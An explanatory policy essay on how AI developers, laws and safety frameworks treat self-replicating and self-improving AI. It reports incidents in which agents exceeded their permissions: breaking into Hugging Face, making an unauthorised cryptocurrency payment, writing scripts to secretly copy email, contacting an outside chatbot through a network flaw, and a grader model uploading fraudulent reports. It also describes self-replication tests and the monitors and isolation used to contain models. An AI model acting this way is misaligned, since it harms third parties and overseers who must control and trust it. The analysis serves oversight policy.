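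OpenAI published its first six reports under the new framework in September, as Forlini reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). By 16 October, it had listed 19 incidents, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one incident, an agent made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use, and OpenAI did not find out until September.

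Weak replicators would probably do best on old, neglected machines, whose owners are the least likely to notice them. If only one attempt in 100,000 led to an investigation, the chance of a warning by the time the replicators had produced ten new copies would fall from 95% to 26%, and it would not reach 95% until they had produced a hundred.

### What companies and governments did

In response to the Hugging Face incident, which it called a "warning shot", OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also began requiring automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff should now pause the activity after a most-severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

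OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from that break-in, so this is weak evidence that they would catch a different incident.

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

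Governments mostly responded with investigations. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Australia set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related cyber incidents. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the suit alleges at least 80 cyber incidents and accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that every major AI company had found the same problem. No court has yet tested the allegations. If there were at least 80 incidents, the 19 on OpenAI's October list were less than a quarter of the total, though the two counts may use different definitions.

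These responses could make companies more careful about what their agents do to other people's systems, but none of them limits how capable an internal model may become.

The incidents continued, but OpenAI may be disclosing them sooner. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports, and the company listed the case within ten days. Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* describes an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI disclosed that case on 18 November, a few weeks after it happened. These short delays could be misleading, because the record omits any autumn incidents that OpenAI has not yet discovered.

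### Capability gains that have no victim

A model that improves at AI research inside a company does not break into anything, so no outsider has a reason to complain. Even the company may see only good results. If companies keep some of their best systems for internal use, as Stix and colleagues expect, outside researchers will know the least about the most capable models. Stix and colleagues also warn that a company could gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions without anyone noticing.

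A company could still notice such gains, because it runs benchmarks on its own models and many of its employees use them. Some results also reach the public. Anthropic, for example, published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. METR's pilot assessment also gave outsiders some evidence about internal agents, though only because four companies agreed to take part.

However, people can see a capability gain without recognising it as dangerous. A rising benchmark score does not show whether a model shares its developer's aims, and in an approved self-improvement loop the company wants the score to rise. Staff may also notice a problem without anyone acting on it, as happened with the message board at OpenAI in May.

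Public benchmarks are also limited because outsiders can usually test a model only after its release. If a company used a model internally for six months first, an outside test could come six months too late.

### What the law requires about internal models

In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. But a law that covers internal use does not necessarily require a company to report it.

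California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), goes furthest. As enacted in 2025, it requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger.

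The summaries cover risk rather than capability, so a company would not have to report merely that an internal model had doubled the speed of its research. The company writes the underlying assessment, and the summaries go to officials, not the public.

SB 53 separately requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. One example is a loss of control that causes death or injury. Another is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare case injured nobody and would probably not qualify. If the same deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the case by 26 August, 15 days before it contacted the Australian agency. The 54 days before discovery would not have counted, because the deadline runs from discovery.

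New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents, but it requires no reports about internal models until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the EU market. An explanatory passage in the Act excludes models used only for internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that did only internal research might therefore be exempt from reporting, although regulators could argue that a model used to build the next commercial one is essential to a product.

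Other industries face stricter rules. Stix and colleagues note that governments can require risk assessments, disclosure of safety information and limits on internal access for biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. They recommend that AI companies give selected officials information about the abilities, test results and safeguards of internal systems, set up bodies to oversee internal deployment, and prepare emergency plans with governments.

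### Warnings that come late or lose their force

Even a visible replicator might not provoke much action. One commenter on the 2026 forecast considered the Hugging Face attack close to an ideal warning because it was dramatic and did little damage. The commenter expected escaped agents to be more of a background nuisance, which people might get used to, as they have to spam and ordinary malware. People might also get used to frequent disclosures if most describe minor harm. California's lawsuit is a sign that this had not happened by November 2026, but it came only four months after the attack.

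A warning might also come after copies have spread. Suppose the number of copies doubles every week. In the five days that Hugging Face took to announce the intrusion, the population would grow by about 60%. In the 84 days between the Medicare incident and OpenAI's email, it would grow 4,096-fold. If Segerie is right that nobody could remove the copies by then, the warning could help people prepare for the next model but would not undo the first escape. If Ngo is right that such copies could not keep up with the frontier, people would still have time to use the warning against more dangerous systems.

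Delay also matters inside a developer. In *AI 2027*, the first model that could survive outside the developer appears about eight months before one that could outmatch the people trying to contain it. A delay as long as the one in the Medicare case would take up about a third of that time. Officials who received a summary every three months would see two or three in those eight months, and the model might have helped design its successor before they read the second.

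A developer could act immediately on a warning about internal improvement, whereas after a warning about proliferation, people would still have to find the escaped copies. A timely warning would therefore be more useful for internal improvement, although internal improvement is less likely to produce one.

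## How safety frameworks rank the two

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, voluntary policies on how they test for dangerous abilities and what they do if a model has one. Most frameworks set a threshold for each ability and list the safeguards required once a model reaches it. The Beijing red line covered copying and improving together, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now treat them separately. Each company began with a threshold or category that included replication and has since downgraded or dropped it, while keeping or adding thresholds for AI research.

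### How replication lost its place

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, made autonomous replication and adaptation a trigger for stricter safeguards. An October 2024 revision turned this trigger into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would not have to apply them. The revision also added a threshold for AI research ability.

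The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. Anthropic had used ARA because it wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It later decided that ARA, at the level it had first considered, did not require the stricter safeguards, but that AI research ability could lead to advances too rapid and unpredictable for it to evaluate. Anthropic dropped replication from these thresholds entirely in February 2026, as Air and colleagues note.

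OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) put self-improvement and self-replication in one category, model autonomy. The second version (2025) separates them. Self-improvement became a tracked category, so OpenAI has to test for it and prepare safeguards. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) became a research category, which OpenAI studies without requiring safeguards. The only response the framework lists for ARA is to make ARA a tracked category.

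For OpenAI to track a harm, the harm has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI thought self-improvement could cause a rapid acceleration that would be hard to monitor, but it considered the threat models for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) "not yet sufficiently mature".

If Segerie is right that nobody could remove escaped copies, ARA would easily meet the last criterion. The severity criterion would be harder to meet, because OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even NotPetya, which caused more than $10 billion in damage, would fall far short, so AI worms could do a great deal of harm without meeting OpenAI's definition.

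OpenAI also defines ARA narrowly, as severe harm that a model could cause without using abilities from the tracked categories. A model that spread by skilled hacking would come under cybersecurity, so OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds still cover part of the danger. Astra was the first model to reach the higher of these thresholds, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a second model followed in November 2026.

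Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware, as well as thresholds for AI research. The next version, in February 2025, dropped the replication threshold and kept those for AI research. An update that September (Google DeepMind, 2025) addressed misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. These could include a model that tried to escape, but the update did not restore a separate threshold for replication.

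### Frameworks that still include replication

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists self-replication, self-improvement and the automation of AI research among the abilities companies should consider when assessing risks such as loss of control, but it does not rank them. The International AI Safety Report 2026 sets no thresholds, because it is meant to summarise evidence for governments.

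Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory test both hazards in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. In their self-replication test, a model has to set up a complete working copy of itself on another machine without supervision, and a new scenario adds persistent threats to terminate the model. Their test of "uncontrolled AI R&D" checks whether agents pick up unsafe habits as they expand their own memory and tools. This is a more modest form of self-improvement than the one in the American frameworks, where the concern is that AI could transform a company's research.

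Seven of the 13 models in the Shanghai study have downloadable weights. Such models accounted for about a third of use on one large platform in late 2025, according to the team. Developers cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them, so they have a particular reason to find out before release whether a model can copy itself.

### The thresholds for AI research

The table compares how the three companies treat the two abilities.

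| | Threshold | Safeguards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, self-improvement, High** | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls | In the framework since April 2025 |
| **OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical** | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI says fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening |
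| **OpenAI, replication** | None | None | Research category since April 2025 |
| **Anthropic, AI research** | Models that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of progress that AI has plausibly caused | Records of all critical AI development, alignment tests, security research, and risk reports with outside review | Revised in July 2026; Anthropic found no sustained doubling with Claude Opus 5.5 |
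| **Anthropic, replication** | None | None | Dropped in February 2026 |
| **Google DeepMind, AI research** | Ability to speed up AI research to a potentially destabilising level | Safety review before release, extended to large-scale internal use | Updated in September 2025 |

In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, developers normally triple both their compute and their algorithmic efficiency each year, for a combined ninefold increase. Fitting two such years into one would give an 81-fold increase. At the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold, the increase would be about 59,000-fold.

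The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this threshold comes too late. At five times the normal pace, seven months would bring almost three years of progress before OpenAI had to stop. OpenAI could stop sooner if it recognised that it had a superhuman research agent, but it would make that judgement itself. According to the essay, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside evaluator had tested.

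The essay proposes that OpenAI halt when METR finds that a model can complete half of all tasks that take people two months. But METR has found it increasingly hard to measure abilities useful for AI research, so this threshold could also be difficult to apply.

Anthropic acknowledges similar difficulties. In July 2026, it clarified that a constant pace of progress would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI. If ideas became so hard to find that human researchers alone could manage only half the usual pace, and AI made up the difference, research would depend heavily on AI without meeting the test for acceleration. It could still meet the other test if AI could replace all the researchers.

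A threshold also matters less if a company can pass it without stopping. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, it has committed to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead or when all its main competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic argues that pausing alone could let less careful developers set the pace. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

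### Revisions since August 2026

In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra approached the Critical cybersecurity threshold. The company's new monitoring added a compute overhead of about 20%.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was preparing a framework to codify this requirement. Because the rule would apply during training, whether or not the model had reached an ability threshold, it would address the risk of self-improvement inside a developer better than tests just before release would.

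OpenAI has also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The limits could rise as safety improved, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. To cross the first, they would have to show that they could monitor the model well enough. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of prediction error, as the closest thing to an IQ score for a model. A limit on general intelligence would not restrict a small model that was good at copying itself.

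### Which measures address which hazard

Weight security mainly addresses proliferation, because it makes the weights harder for thieves or the model itself to take. For models that reach its research threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Weight security offers little protection against a misaligned model that stays on the company's own systems. In 2025, Anthropic said that its threat models for AI research "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and instead involve sabotage by AI systems inside the company.

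OpenAI's safeguards for High self-improvement poorly match the hazard because they specifically require only security controls. These include access limits and round-the-clock monitoring, which might expose a hidden self-improvement loop but would do little about an approved one. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models with High cybersecurity ability, but not for High self-improvement alone. It may require a report on such safeguards if the model can also carry out long attacks without human direction.

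Identity checks on everyone who rents compute would make it harder for an escaped model to get chips. OpenAI's framework includes identity checks, but only for customers who use its models, so cloud companies and governments would have to run the wider checks. These would not stop a worm that stole its compute, or a model improving itself on its developer's own chips.

When AI improves itself inside a developer, oversight of internal use matters more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), describes the safeguards at each stage.

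During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access, inside three layers of isolation, and has groups of its strongest models try to break out. A central "Control Room" can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The Control Room can do this even if a researcher's program has no stop function, and output also stops if the Control Room fails.

A quick shutdown helps only if somebody orders it. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a network flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. At 100 tokens a second, an agent could produce 900,000 tokens in that time, but only 3,500 in 35 seconds.

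When employees start using a model for ordinary work, OpenAI removes much of this isolation. The model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI tests the alignment of all frontier models before this stage and monitors them during it. But a model in a sanctioned loop could still have wide access, and monitors would have to distinguish sabotage from its assigned research.

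Outside assessment can help because a company has commercial reasons to trust a productive model. The assessors in OpenAI's pilot programme work on site, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes and publishing results. Anthropic must give outside reviewers 30 days to comment publicly on a risk report if a model has reached the research threshold and the public report omits important information, or if the trust that oversees the company asks for a review. The reviewers can criticise a decision but cannot overrule it.

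Data-centre security addresses both hazards. Limits on network traffic make it harder to move weights out, and restricting what agents can run or change makes it harder for them to divert chips or tamper with training. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

### Whether one threshold could cover both

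One could argue that a threshold for AI research makes a separate replication threshold unnecessary. Improving a frontier model takes more skill than copying one, so a model that reaches the research threshold can probably replicate too. Strong safeguards for that model would then cover both hazards.

But if replication is easier, models will be able to do it before they reach the research threshold. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a third of the runs it did not refuse, although it very probably could not replace Anthropic's research staff. The ability to replicate can also improve quickly without a larger model. In tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained full control of the target in 36% of runs but never produced a working copy. Its successor, which is the same size, gained control in 81% of runs and produced a working copy in 13%.

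A research threshold might not reliably identify which models can self-replicate. A model could be excellent at designing experiments but poor at earning money or at stealth, a weakness METR has already found in agents.

However, a replication threshold at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have stopped the Qwen models, because a company's framework applies only to its own systems. Weight security would not have stopped them either, because in some of Air and colleagues' runs, agents downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. A separate threshold would matter most for developers that release weights, because they could test a model for replication before deciding whether to release it.

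A replication threshold would add less protection for models that stay on a company's servers. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High biological or cybersecurity ability already needs security controls that make escape harder. The threshold could still require the company to test how long the model might survive outside those servers and to plan how to help trace copies. Even a checkpoint like the one Anthropic adopted in 2024 could prompt this work without requiring a pause.

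The importance of this gap depends on how much harm weak replicators could do. If they are no worse than ordinary malware, defenders could treat them as a cybersecurity problem, and developers could save their strictest safeguards for models that might transform AI research. But if large numbers of weak copies could cause severe harm, safeguards triggered by the research threshold would come too late.
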